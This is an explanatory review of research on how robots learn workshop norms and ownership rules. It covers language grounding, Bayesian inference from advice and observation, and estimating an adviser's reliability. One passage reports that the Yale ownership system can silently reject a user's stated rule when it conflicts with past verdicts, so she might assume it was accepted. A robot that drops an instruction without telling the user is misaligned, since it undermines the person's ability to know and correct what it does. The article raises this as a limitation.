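Learning from paired words and episodes takes many examples because each pair reveals little. A worker's sentence is matched to a whole clip, without marking which word goes with which movement. The learner has to see each word with many movements, and each movement with many words, before it can separate them. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019) likewise predicted that grounding would require more data than rewarding an agent's progress directly. Robots have even fewer examples to learn from than game-playing agents. Can, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations*, judged that the millions of examples needed to learn vision and language together did not exist for robots, so they taught their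 system language in artificial grid worlds.

A robot can also learn words by acting on them. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) tested this in simulation in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) that *Science Advances* published in 2026. Their robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. In each trial it faced two objects and heard a command containing a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "watch magenta pillar". It earned a reward for obeying. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even by accident, a second voice named what it had done.

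The robot also earned rewards for moving unpredictably and for being curious. The researchers measured curiosity by how much each new observation changed the robot's estimate of its situation. The robot therefore earned more for an action with a surprising result than for one whose result it had predicted.

There were 180 possible commands, and the robots practised 60 of them. After 60,000 trials, they succeeded on 85.1% of attempts at the other 120. Robots without the curiosity reward succeeded on 41%, and needed 120,000 trials to reach 80.8%. Success also depended on the variety of commands. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to allow only 48 commands and again trained the robots on a third of them, the success rate on the rest was 29%.

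If each trial took a real robot one minute, 60,000 trials would take nearly six weeks of continuous work. In that time, the robot would learn to understand six verbs, six colours and five shapes. None of the commands forbade anything, and none applied beyond the trial in which the robot heard it. Tinker and colleagues list the slow learning as a limitation. They suggest that robots could start with some trained perception and movement, and ask for clarification.

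A robot exploring a workshop breaks norms in order to learn them, and curiosity would also make this problem worse. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that halfway through training, the robots were still knocking objects over, though no task required it. This seemed to help them learn what words meant.

### The purpose of a rule usually goes unstated

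Suppose Ana has told the robot not to take her tools, and the robot has grounded every word. One night the roof leaks onto her bench. The robot could easily move her hand planes to a dry shelf, but it leaves them to rust because of her instruction.

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) would call this keeping the letter of a norm and missing its spirit. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* uses "spirit" to mean the unstated purposes and priorities that tell people how to follow a norm when circumstances change. For example, a moderator asks someone who keeps interrupting to stop talking. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed together, still obeying her first request. Or a host puts out cookies with a sign that says "Take One", then takes back the dish with everything left on it, having technically taken one thing.

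They argue that adding more conditions to the rule doesn't solve this, because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. Ana could add "unless the roof leaks", but she would also have to think of fires, floods and woodworm.

The spirit of a norm is also hard to learn from people's reactions. Arnold and Scheutz observe that someone who follows a rule perversely seldom gets the reprimand or fine that a violation would bring. Instead, people roll their eyes, shake their heads or stop trusting him. A robot that learns only from clear sanctions would miss many of these mistakes. It may also have no time to learn. When a spill makes a shop floor dangerous, a manager might tell a cleaning robot to do another aisle because this one isn't safe. The robot needs a concept of safety that it can apply at once, because it can't mop the spill a few times to find out what she means.

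They conclude that robots need both common-sense inference and data. Inference would let a robot act on a reason it has just heard, explain itself, and accept correction. Data would supply patterns that nobody thinks to state, such as how people move in a hospital corridor. The same norm can also take very different forms, so it is hard to define by a fixed set of visible features. People pay for goods at counters, at self-service machines, or at a table a clerk has set up outside, and a robot has to recognise all of these as paying.

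Arnold and Scheutz make a strong case against using rules alone or data alone, but they rely on hypothetical scenarios rather than an experiment, and they leave the design of a system that combines the two as a challenge for researchers. It is also hard to tell when a robot has understood the spirit of a norm, because people themselves disagree about that. For example, Ana might be delighted to find her planes on a dry shelf, or annoyed that the robot had touched them.

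### One "no" fits many rules

Suppose the robot picks up a chisel from Ana's bench and she says "No." The robot concludes that she doesn't want it to touch anything with a wooden handle, so it stops using the broom.

This is a bad guess, but one "no" cannot rule it out. Suppose the robot has recorded ten facts about the event, such as that the object was sharp, it had a wooden handle, it lay on Ana's bench, and it was morning. The rule might be that the robot must not pick up anything when some combination of these facts holds. Each fact may or may not belong to the combination, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules fit the "no".

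Varied cases narrow the possibilities quickly. If Ana objects again when only five of the ten facts hold, and the same rule explains both objections, 32 possible rules remain. If she then allows an act when four of those five hold, 16 remain. But if the robot always tidies her bench in the same order at the same time of day, it could collect dozens of objections that share all ten facts and rule out nothing. The colleague who wondered whether Ana's rule covered four chisels or twelve tools had an easier problem, because he had already dismissed the handles and the time of day as irrelevant.

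Arnold and Scheutz note that people's conduct, including their demonstrations, leaves a similar doubt about whether an act was obligatory or just the best option available. A robot that confuses the two may still copy the act correctly until it becomes inconvenient. At that point, a person would still meet an obligation but would drop a preference.

### The facts behind the rule are uncertain too

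The robot could understand Ana's rule and still take her drill because it mistakenly believed the drill belonged to everyone.

Even what a robot can see is often uncertain. The vision system that Can and colleagues used might give an object a 65% chance of being an apple and a 35% chance of being a pear, and it sometimes mistook green apples for pears. They realised that an instruction can help identify objects, since someone who asks for the apple to the right of the black mug implies that there is an apple there. Their method considers different ways of labelling the objects in view and gives more weight to those that fit the instruction.

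As a simplified example, suppose the vision system gives the object beside the mug a 35% chance of being an apple and a 65% chance of being a pear. Suppose also that the instruction would refer to this object 90% of the time if it were an apple and 10% of the time if it were a pear. By Bayes' rule, the instruction raises the chance that it is an apple to 83%, so the robot can use language to correct a mistake in its vision.

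The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Can and colleagues' system recognised 101 kinds of object, so two objects could be labelled in 10,201 ways. They therefore kept only the two most likely labels for each object. Ownership would multiply the possibilities in the same way, and a camera cannot detect it. If each of twelve tools could belong to any of five people, there would be about 244 million possible assignments.

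Uncertainty about facts also makes it harder to learn the rule. If Ana objects when the robot takes the drill, either the drill is hers or her rule also covers shared tools. A robot that is certain the drill is shared will revise the rule, while one that is certain the rule covers only her own tools will conclude that the drill is hers. Either conclusion could be wrong, and the mistake would distort how the robot interpreted her next objection.

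### A new rule has to override an old habit

After months of practice, the robot puts any loose tool on the wall rack. Then Ana says her chisels should stay on her bench. An engineer retrains the network with penalties for moving chisels, and the robot starts leaving everyone's screwdrivers on the benches too. The same numbers in the network produce both behaviours, so changing them to affect how the robot handles chisels also affects how it handles screwdrivers. Researchers call the severe form of this problem catastrophic forgetting.

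Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the rule separate from the habit, which avoids the damage but doesn't settle which should take priority. Suppose the robot has learned a value of 9 for racking a chisel and 6 for leaving it alone. Advice that subtracts 2 from the value of racking lowers it to 7, so the robot still moves the chisel. A larger penalty would fix this case, but it might also stop the robot from moving a chisel that was about to fall on someone's foot. Further practice could also raise the value of racking until it outweighed the advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues regarded this ability to unlearn advice as a benefit, which it may well be in football.

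Tinker and colleagues studied a related problem by swapping two commands. A robot told to "watch magenta pillar" was rewarded for being near the green pole, and a robot told to be near the green pole was rewarded for watching the magenta pillar. After 60,000 trials, the ten robots averaged 51% on the swapped commands, with individual scores from 5% to 90%. Nine of them did well on these commands early on, then got worse, then improved again. The researchers traced internal representations in detail in only one robot. Halfway through training, its representation of the swapped "watch magenta pillar" command lay among those of the ordinary "watch" commands. By the end, it had moved close to those of the "be near" commands.

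This resembles the way children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. As the robots learned the general pattern, they also applied it to the exceptions. They succeeded on only 74% of ordinary untrained commands, compared with 85.1% in the main experiment. The two exceptions may have made the rest harder to learn, although the study did not test this directly. These robots trained with the exceptions from the first trial and had tens of thousands more trials to recover, whereas Ana would expect her robot to follow an exception the same afternoon she gave it.

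### What pretrained language models have changed

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, and a vision-language model also takes images. These models have helped robots most with grounding. An engineer no longer has to pay people to describe thousands of clips before a robot can make sense of "put the chisel on the shelf". The model has already learned general words such as "chisel" and "shelf", but what "my tools" or "the good saw" refers to still depends on the particular workshop.

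An engineer can also give these models a rule by including Ana's sentence in the text they receive before each decision. The rule can affect the robot's behaviour at once, without retraining, and it doesn't erase old habits because none of the model's stored numbers change. But it may not override what the model learned in training, or a separately trained controller that moves the arm. It also stops affecting the robot if Ana's sentence drops out of the text.

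Unstated purposes are harder to judge. Arnold and Scheutz considered training language models on human feedback, in which people compare possible responses and their preferences become a reward. They expected only incremental progress, and asked whether 100 comparisons, 1,000 or more would capture a request such as "wait for your turn". That objection now looks weaker, because a pretrained model has already processed many accounts of people waiting their turn, or failing to, before anyone compares its responses. Tests are needed to show how reliably current models apply this knowledge when they control a robot. Arnold and Scheutz's other objections have held up better. People may disagree about which response is right, or find both equally bad, and then their preferences are little help in learning the norm.

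Pretraining helps less with the ambiguity of a single "no". A pretrained model can judge that Ana more likely objected because the chisel is hers than because it has a wooden handle, which removes many silly hypotheses. But neither the model nor a person could tell from one objection whether she minds about just her chisels or all her tools. The robot also can't learn who owns the drill from text written elsewhere. It has to find that out from what people say and do in the workshop, while it is still unsure what the rule covers.

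## Treating words and events as evidence for the same hypotheses

Ana has told the robot not to take her tools. A few days later, she sees it take a mallet she left on the common shelf, and she keeps planing without objecting. The robot can list the rules Ana might have in mind and work out, for each one, how likely she would be to say what she said and how likely she would be to let it take the mallet. It then uses both her words and her reaction to update the probabilities it assigns to those rules.

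Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a computer model that learns video games in this way, from playing them and from reading another player's advice. They write the calculation as

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory, a complete candidate set of rules. E is what the learner has experienced and L is what someone has told it. P(T) is the prior probability of the theory. P(E | T) is the probability of those events if the theory is correct, and P(L | T) is the probability that a speaker who believed the theory would say those words.

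Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that once the rules are fixed, the words do not depend on the events. This is reasonable for advice written before the learner started playing, but less reasonable for what Ana says, since she is often responding to what the robot has just done.

### A worked example from the workshop

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot considers three rules that could lie behind "Don't take my tools" and starts by treating them as equally likely. Her words fit a complete ban best, so they have a probability of 0.6 under that rule, and 0.3 and 0.1 under the other two. Under a complete ban, she would probably have objected when the robot took the mallet, so her silence has a probability of 0.1. Under the other two rules, the robot did nothing wrong, because she was not using the mallet and it was not on her bench, so her silence has a probability of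 0.9.

| Possible rule | Probability of her words | Probability of her silence | Posterior from words alone | Posterior from silence alone | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take Ana's tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Don't take them while she is using them | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Take nothing from her bench | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

To get the last column, the robot multiplies the two probabilities for each rule, which gives 0.06, 0.27 and 0.09, and divides each result by their total, 0.42. Her words alone favour the complete ban. Her silence alone makes the ban unlikely but leaves the other two rules tied. Together, they make the rule about tools in use clearly the most probable.

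The result depends heavily on how likely the robot thinks it is that Ana noticed the mallet. If it assumes only an even chance, her silence has a probability of 0.55 under the complete ban and 0.95 under the other rules. The posteriors become 0.46, 0.40 and 0.13, and the complete ban is again the most probable rule.

A probability of 0.64 is also a weak basis for acting. Suppose the robot did see her notice the mallet, and now wants a chisel that is lying unused on her bench. The most probable rule allows the robot to take it, but the other two forbid it, so taking it has a 36% chance of breaking a rule. The robot would do better to ask. If it took the chisel anyway and she objected, the posteriors would change to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, assuming that she objects nine times in ten when a rule forbids something and once in ten otherwise. The rule about her bench, which her words had supported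 least, would now be the most likely.

The robot may also be unsure whether the mallet is hers. It can then assign a probability to each combination of a rule and an owner. The robot that Tan and colleagues built used Bayes' rule to infer owners.

### Where the probabilities come from

A real learner needs a source for figures like 0.6 and 0.3. Ho and Gureckis (2023), in *Learning from language and experience*, wrote them by hand for a very simple task. Their simulated learners had 20 turns at a slot machine whose three arms paid 40, 41 and 60 on average, and some learners received a hint first. They turned each hint into a formula that gave a weight to every possible set of payouts. For "Arm 1 is around 40", the weight fell gradually as the arm's average moved away from 40. For "Arm 3 is the best", the weight was zero for any set of payouts in which another arm was better.

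If the hint is false and the true payouts get a weight of zero, no amount of experience can bring them back into consideration, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A robot that gave zero probability to every reading of Ana's sentence except the literal one would have the same problem.

Colas and colleagues needed a method that could handle whatever people wrote. They used ten games made of coloured squares. A player controls the dark blue square and at first doesn't know what the other colours do. Yellow might kill the player, or green might be something to collect. Each theory is a short program that specifies how every colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, and how a player wins or loses. The prior favours simple theories, for instance by giving any two colours only a 25% chance of affecting each other.

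Because a theory is a program, the computer can run it. To find P(E | T), the model returns to an earlier moment in the game, repeats the action it took, and simulates the result 20 times under the theory. If yellow moved left in the real game and moves left in 15 of the 20 simulations, that event gets a probability of 0.75. The model does this for each movement, disappearance, reward, win and loss, and multiplies the results.

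The researchers computed P(L | T) with the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B. They gave it a description of the theory and told it to write advice for a future player, then measured the probability it assigned to the exact message the learner had received. A message warning players to avoid yellow is more probable under a theory in which yellow kills the player. Any exact sentence is very improbable, but the calculation uses only how much more probable it is under one theory than under another.

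Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model doesn't accurately represent how people speak, and they reply with the same point. But the comparisons between theories still have to be roughly right. If people often say "never" when they mean "not while I'm working" and the language model doesn't account for this, the ratio will be wrong too.

### Searching with twenty theories

Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the model can't test them all and instead keeps 20 at a time. In each round, it copies the more probable theories, drops the less probable ones, and then tries changing one rule in each remaining theory. It always keeps a change that makes the theory more probable. If a change makes the theory half as probable, the model keeps it half the time, which helps the search move on from theories that are probable but wrong.

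When the researchers used ten theories, the model ran faster but sometimes failed to find a good theory soon enough to survive. Getting probabilities from the language model took most of the computing time. A complete run took between an hour and a day on one high-end graphics processor.

Language also affects which changes the model tries. The language model reads the advice and answers multiple-choice questions about single rules, such as what happens to the player on touching yellow. Every question includes the option "I don't know", and the language model is told not to guess beyond the message. For example, advice that orange kills the player does not establish what happens to orange. Half of the probability of trying a new rule comes from these answers, and the other half from a general procedure that ignores the advice.

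In the workshop, Ana's sentence would lead the robot to try rules about tools, owners and taking before rules about wooden handles. Ideally this would save time without changing the final probabilities. But the published method for accepting changes does not correct for the advice having made some changes more likely to be proposed. The words can therefore count twice, once in choosing what to try and again in judging it, and may get more weight than Bayes' rule would give them.

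After updating its theories, the model chooses its next action, favoring actions that could help it win and actions whose results the theories predict differently. If 12 of the 20 theories predict that yellow kills the player and eight predict that nothing happens, touching yellow has an exploration value of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. If all 20 predict the same result, the exploration value is zero. When the model plans, it uses only the most probable theory. In the workshop example, a robot that planned this way would take the unused chisel and disregard the 36% chance that a rule forbade it.

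### What advice did for people and for the model

Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people online and kept the results of 120. Each person played five of the ten games and had 15 lives to complete four levels of each. Forty learned only by playing, forty also read advice from an earlier human player, and forty also read advice that the computer model had written after playing. After each game, players wrote advice, and they earned a bonus if a later reader did well. The researchers also ran the model 20 times per game in each condition, with the same messages.

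With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The researchers also used a score from 0 to 1 that combined how many levels a player completed and how quickly. Human advice raised this score by 0.12 for people and 0.04 for the model. Advice from the model raised it more, by 0.15 for people and 0.088 for the model, although for people the difference between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance.

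In four of the games, people and models that had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In a game where players had to combine objects to make tools, those who had read about the combinations found the essential ones 43% to 83% faster. Advice helped people least in games that mainly needed quick reactions. The reduction in deaths matters most for norms, because it shows that a learner can use words to avoid harmful mistakes it would otherwise have to learn from.

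The model could use only advice that it could connect to a rule of the game. Players wrote that orange was "like terminator", or suggested taking time to look for safe patterns, and other people understood this advice but the model struggled to use it. When the researchers had the model write advice based on what human players had experienced, other copies of the model learned more from it than from the players' own messages, so the difficulty seems to lie in how people expressed their advice rather than in what they knew. Ana might well tell a robot of this kind to "treat my bench like an operating theatre", and it would have trouble using that advice.

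The model also did much better than two other programs. The first, a reinforcement learning agent that used a neural network and had no explicit theories, completed no levels in ten lives. With 2,000 attempts per game, it could solve four of the games but still completed no levels in three others. The second, LLaMA-3.1-70B playing directly with written notes and step-by-step reasoning, never completed more than one level of a game, and in seven of the ten games it often completed none. Human advice did not significantly help it.

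These comparisons favour explicit theories, but the Bayesian model had a large advantage. The researchers gave it the language in which the games were written, a game engine that could run any theory, and the exact colour and position of each object. The right answer was always among its hypotheses. Language models have also improved a lot since LLaMA-3.1-70B, from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do. The researchers argued that more attempts would not have helped LLaMA, because its written reasoning showed persistent trouble inferring rules and carrying out plans.

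A further test separated the two uses of language, which were guiding the search for theories and judging them. When the researchers used advice only to judge theories, the model's score fell by 0.058, though it was still 0.030 better than with learning from play alone. The total gain from model-written advice was 0.088, so about two thirds of it seems to have come from guiding the search. This guidance could matter even more for a robot with far more possible rules to consider.

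The researchers also had models teach each other. Each copy played with only two lives and then wrote advice for the next, for ten generations. Scores rose in the eight games that the first generation had not mastered, but in two of them, later generations sometimes did worse. One of those two games had two good strategies, and a message could describe only one, so the next model sometimes failed to explore the other. Likewise, if a workshop robot told its replacement only "leave her bench alone", the replacement might miss the more useful rule about tools in use.

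### When the adviser is wrong

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, someone wrote a message wrongly warning that green blocks were dangerous. The person who read it avoided the blocks completely for the first three attempts, and so did the model. Other players touched green blocks about five times on average in the same period.

The model's way of exploring helps explain this. If green is deadly in all 20 theories after a confident warning, touching green has no exploration value and the model plans to avoid it, so it never gets the experience that would show the warning is false. Preschoolers in the pipe-toy experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues also explored less after a full lesson, a comparison Colas and colleagues make too.

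In their slides for a 2026 conference, Colas and colleagues say they assumed the adviser "knows what they're talking about". The rules of a game shape what an adviser experiences, her experience shapes what she believes, and her beliefs shape what she writes. To infer the rules from her advice, a learner would have to work backwards through all three steps. Because the researchers assumed that the adviser's beliefs are correct, their learner only has to work back through the last one. This makes the calculation manageable, but it also means the model can't infer that its adviser was mistaken.

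A learner can drop this assumption by treating the speaker's reliability as another unknown. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several ways of doing this. One, taken from Bovens and Hartmann, treats an unreliable speaker as a randomiser, whose statements have no connection with the truth. Real speakers don't talk at random, but this model reasonably represents a speaker the learner knows very little about.

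Suppose that Ana's sentence is uninformative half the time, as it might be if she snaps it out of irritation, whatever her actual rule is. In those cases, her words have the same probability under all three rules, say one third. Averaging this with the original figures gives 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22 for her words. Combining these with her silence about the mallet gives posteriors of 0.09 for the complete ban, 0.54 for the rule about tools in use, and 0.37 for the rule about her bench, compared with 0.14, 0.64 and 0.21 when the robot trusted her words fully. The complete ban becomes less probable because her words were the only evidence for it, and the rule about her bench becomes more probable because her words had counted against it.

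After the mallet event, the robot also lowers its probability that Ana's sentence was informative from 50% to 40%, because her silence was unlikely under the rule that her words best supported. It would then give less weight to another instruction from her.

Because this kind of learner judges a speaker by what it already believes, one that starts with a false belief will lose trust in people who tell it the truth. Philosophers call the difficulty of establishing a source's reliability without an independent check the bootstrapping problem. Merdes and colleagues tested two leading models in simulations and concluded that neither solves it. Some models also allow for speakers who are systematically wrong. A robot using one of these could come to treat Ana's prohibitions as evidence that she doesn't mind, which seems a worse mistake than trusting her too much.

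Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, tested agents that estimate an adviser's reliability as they go. Their simulated advisers recommended actions, with probabilities given by

P(adviser recommends an action) ∝ exp(λ × value of that action)

where λ measures how good the adviser is. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser with λ = 0 recommends each of them a third of the time. With λ = 1, the adviser recommends the best one 67% of the time, and with λ = 5 almost always. The agent gave probabilities to five types of adviser, from completely random to nearly perfect, and updated them together with its beliefs about the situation.

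In a game of catching a moving opponent, an agent without advice averaged −10.7 points. With a poor adviser, agents that ignored the adviser's reliability did worse, scoring between −13.7 and −12.7. The agent that estimated reliability scored −8.0, so it benefited somewhat even from poor advice. With a good adviser, it scored −2.8, close to the −2.3 of an agent with perfect information.

In another version, the agent could choose when to ask for advice. When the adviser was completely random, an agent that always assumed high quality asked about 22 times per round. The adaptive agent asked 0.33 times on average, but still did slightly worse than an agent that never asked. When an adviser's quality changed during the game, agents that allowed for change adjusted faster, but those that expected it too often could not keep a precise estimate of the quality. An agent that allows for change might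 suit a workshop where people are more careful in the morning than at the end of the day.

Asmar and Kochenderfer note that real advice may not follow their formula, and that real changes in reliability usually have identifiable causes, such as a new operator. Their agents knew the rules and aims of the game from the start and were uncertain only about things such as the opponent's position. The workshop robot has to estimate Ana's reliability and the rules at the same time. This is harder because the robot has less to check her advice against.

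### How people judge an adviser

Colas and colleagues address the problem of wrong advice by noting that people compare what others tell them with what they already know before accepting it. They conclude that computer models will need ways to judge how reliable advice is and to adjust their exploration accordingly. They cite *Knowledge matters* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2013), which describes children's trust in testimony as rational inference from their existing knowledge of the physical and social world.

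Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, show that four- and five-year-olds already do this. An adult told the children that one of two blocks was better at making a machine play music, and either claimed to know this or admitted that she was guessing. The children then saw the other block work more often. They were more likely to stick with the adult's choice if she had claimed to know. When she then recommended one of two new blocks, they were less likely to try it than children who had not seen evidence against her first claim. In a second experiment, the other block worked every time, and most children chose it over the one she had recommended.

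Adults also consider whether a speaker's confidence was justified. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) compared children and adults with a Bayesian model of testimony in five studies. Adults were more forgiving of someone who guessed wrongly and admitted guessing than of someone who was confidently wrong. Four-year-olds mostly considered only whether the speaker had been right, and three-year-olds showed little sign of considering even that. The model also separates how knowledgeable a person is in general from whether she knows about a particular thing. A robot needs this distinction, since Ana knows which chisels are hers but may only be guessing who owns the drill.

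But people do not always judge advice this well. The players in the video games had read that messages might contain mistakes, but one still avoided the harmless green blocks. Adults in the mouse game also kept trusting a false hint. A robot that copied people would learn some useful methods for judging advice, but also some of their tendency to trust it for too long.

### From the rules of a game to the norms of a workshop

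The games resemble norm learning because each player must combine general statements with single events. But the rules of a game work like laws of nature. If yellow kills the player, it does so every time, whether or not anyone sees. People react less consistently when someone breaks a social norm. Ana may not notice a violation, or may be too polite to mention it. On a bad day, she may also object to something that no rule forbids.

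A theory of the game is therefore enough to predict what will happen in it, but to calculate P(E | T) in the workshop, the robot would need a model of when Ana pays attention and how she reacts, as well as a theory of the norms. The earlier change from 0.64 to 0.40 for the rule about tools in use came entirely from doubt about whether she had noticed. A robot that used the game model unchanged would treat every silence as reliable evidence.

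The real world also lacks the tidy symbols of a video game. Colas and colleagues accept that extending their method to continuous and more complex settings would take advances in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), probabilistic inference and hardware. They are optimistic because people already write programs, such as physics engines, that simulate complicated systems, and language models are getting better at writing code. This is a good reply where the difficulty is representing objects and movements, but it is less convincing for norms. A physics engine can predict what happens when the robot drops a chisel, but to predict whether Ana will mind, a programmer would first have to decide what the possible norms are and what each would lead her to do.

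## A robot that learned ownership rules from commands and examples

When someone calls out "Don't, that's Casey's!" to stop a robot from taking a mug, they tell it who owns the mug, that it may not pick this mug up, and a general rule (it may not do so because the mug is Casey's). Tan and colleagues designed their Yale system to use all three kinds of information, and to handle remarks that contain only one, such as "Don't throw this wallet away" (a verdict on one object), "Don't touch dirty things" (a rule), and "This is my desk" (an ownership claim). In 2018 the researchers knew of no earlier work applying norm learning specifically to ownership.

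A robot that knows who owns a chisel still needs rules to know what it may do with the chisel. The researchers therefore had the robot learn both owners and rules. To keep the range of possible rules small, they had it learn only prohibitions on its own actions, such as picking an object up or throwing it away. The robot assumed that any action was allowed unless a rule or verdict forbade it.

### Rules, verdicts and owners

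The robot stored its general rules as short statements in logic. For example,

forbid trash if ownedBy any

means that the robot must not throw away an object that belongs to anybody. Other conditions could mention an object's colour, the area where it lay, or anything else the robot's sensors could readily detect.

The robot was often unsure of the facts, so it could treat a rule as applying with some probability. Suppose it knows of only one person, Alexis, and is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to her. A rule against throwing away owned objects then applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. A user sets the minimum probability at which the robot obeys a rule. The robot keeps the wallet if this threshold is 0.7 but throws it away if the threshold is 0.8.

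A second store held permissions for specific objects. The robot checked this store before acting, so the store could also hold exceptions. For example, a robot might be allowed to handle everything Blake owns except his favourite pencil. The robot also learned its rules by using these records as examples.

For each object, the robot stored the probability that each person owned it. These probabilities could add up to more than one, because people sometimes own things together. If Alexis and Blake both claimed a toolbox, the robot recorded it as jointly theirs.

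This design can store Ana's sentence as a rule, whereas a trained network has no obvious place to store it. The robot can also cite the rule behind a refusal. But someone has to supply every term that a rule can contain and a way for the robot to detect it. If the robot has no term for "in use", it can't learn that Ana minds only while she is working.

### Learning from a verdict on one object

Rule induction means finding general rules that fit a set of labelled examples. Most methods start with a large, fixed set of examples, but a robot gets its examples one at a time and shouldn't change all its rules after each one. The researchers wrote four procedures for this situation. Two handle verdicts on single objects, and two handle rules that a person states directly.

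Suppose the workshop robot is allowed to pick up a red bucket that belongs to nobody, and Ana then forbids it to pick up her red chisel. To explain the prohibition, the robot starts with a rule that has no conditions, "never pick anything up", which forbids the chisel but wrongly forbids the bucket too. The robot then tries adding conditions, keeping the most promising versions at each step. "Never pick up red things" still forbids the bucket. The robot prefers "never pick up Ana's things" because it forbids the chisel but not the bucket.

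If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the bucket is Ana's, the preferred rule counts as 0.2 of a mistake. The robot adds the best rule it finds only if that rule's mistakes add up to less than a set limit, and it deletes any rules that the new one makes redundant.

Ana then allows the robot to pick up her hammer from the common shelf. The robot's new rule wrongly forbids this, so it looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the hammer and as few forbidden objects as possible, such as "Ana's things on the common shelf". It subtracts this from the original rule to get "never pick up Ana's things unless they are on the common shelf". If it finds no good way to separate the hammer from the forbidden objects, it keeps the old rule and treats the hammer as a single exception.

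### Learning from a stated rule

If Ana says "Don't touch my things", the robot first checks whether its existing rules already forbid this. If they don't, it runs the same kind of search but starts from her rule instead of an empty one. It adds conditions only to avoid forbidding acts that someone has allowed. If nobody has allowed anything that conflicts with her rule, the robot accepts it as stated.

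If she instead states a permission, such as "You can take anything on the common shelf", the robot narrows the permission until it covers as few forbidden examples as possible, then subtracts it from every rule.

Both procedures end with a test. If even the narrowed version conflicts with too many stored examples, the robot does not adopt it. Past verdicts can therefore override what Ana has just said. The published procedures don't include telling her about the rejection, so she might reasonably assume that the robot had accepted her instruction.

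A rule from Ana that passes the test joins the same list as the rules the robot worked out for itself, and it isn't marked as hers. Later examples can narrow it just as they narrow the others. Maclin and Shavlik's network could lose advice in a similar way, but it did so when ignoring the advice earned more reward. The Yale robot changes a rule only when a verdict conflicts with it. This difference is useful because successfully clearing Ana's bench is not, by itself, evidence that she wanted it cleared.

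### Why a rule may become narrower but not wider

When someone says "Don't touch my stuff!", they may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it!" They almost never mean "Don't touch people's stuff!", even if the robot ought to learn that norm too. Tan and colleagues therefore let the robot add conditions to a stated rule but not remove any. They based this on two of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and that they keep to what is relevant. A speaker can leave out a condition that is obvious from the context, but if she had meant a wider rule, she would have had no reason to mention that the things were hers.

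The assumption is sensible for possessives, but it doesn't hold for every rule. If Ana puts up a notice saying "No coffee on the benches", she presumably minds tea as well and mentions coffee only because it's the most common problem. A robot that could only narrow her rule would put tea on her bench until someone objected. In Arnold and Scheutz's terms, it could correct a rule whose letter covers more than its spirit, but not one whose letter covers less.

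The robot can still learn a wider rule from examples. If Ana, Ben and Casey each forbid it to take something of theirs, it may use the procedure for single verdicts to infer a rule that explains all three, "never take anything that belongs to anybody." So the system treats an instruction as the broadest rule the speaker could have meant, and learns anything broader from examples.

### Working out who owns what

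To apply a rule about Ana's things, the robot needs some idea of which things are hers. The simplest evidence is a person's claim to own an object. For objects that nobody had claimed, the robot used kernel logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability that a person owns an object from its similarity to objects with known owners. It compared objects by position, colour, and how recently each person had handled them. If Ana had just put down an unclaimed chisel among her tools, the robot would assign a high probability to it being hers.

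A prohibition also provides evidence about owners. Suppose the robot gives a box a 0.3 probability of belonging to Ana, and its rules forbid throwing away anything of hers. They would also forbid throwing away the box for some other reason with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because it may be in a protected area. Someone then tells the robot not to throw the box away. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is Ana's becomes

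(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81

The result depends on what else could explain the prohibition. If Ana and Ben each had an independent 0.3 probability of owning the box, and ownership were the only reason to forbid throwing it away, each probability would rise to about 0.59, because the prohibition would imply that somebody owns the box but not who. If Ana were the only possible owner and no other rule applied, the probability that she owns it would rise from 0.3 to 1. The robot would become certain after one remark because the formula doesn't allow for a speaker who is mistaken or has a reason missing from the robot's rules.

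The robot could also go wrong by using the same evidence twice. If it guessed from a chisel's position that the chisel was Ana's, used this guess to learn a rule, and then used the rule to become surer that the chisel was hers, it would gain confidence without learning anything new. To prevent this, the researchers let guesses from position, colour and handling serve as priors for Bayes' rule, but did not feed the resulting posteriors back into those guesses or into rule learning. The robot reported the posterior when a user asked who owned an object.

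A drawback of this precaution is that when an objection convinces the robot that one unclaimed chisel is Ana's, the robot is no more likely to think the chisel next to it is also hers. A person would probably infer that immediately.

### Changing the rule or changing the owner

When a prohibition conflicts with what the robot expects, either its rules or its beliefs about who owns what could be at fault. Suppose it has a rule against taking other people's things, believes the drill is shared, and is told "Don't take the drill". It could conclude that the drill belongs to someone, or that another rule applies to drills.

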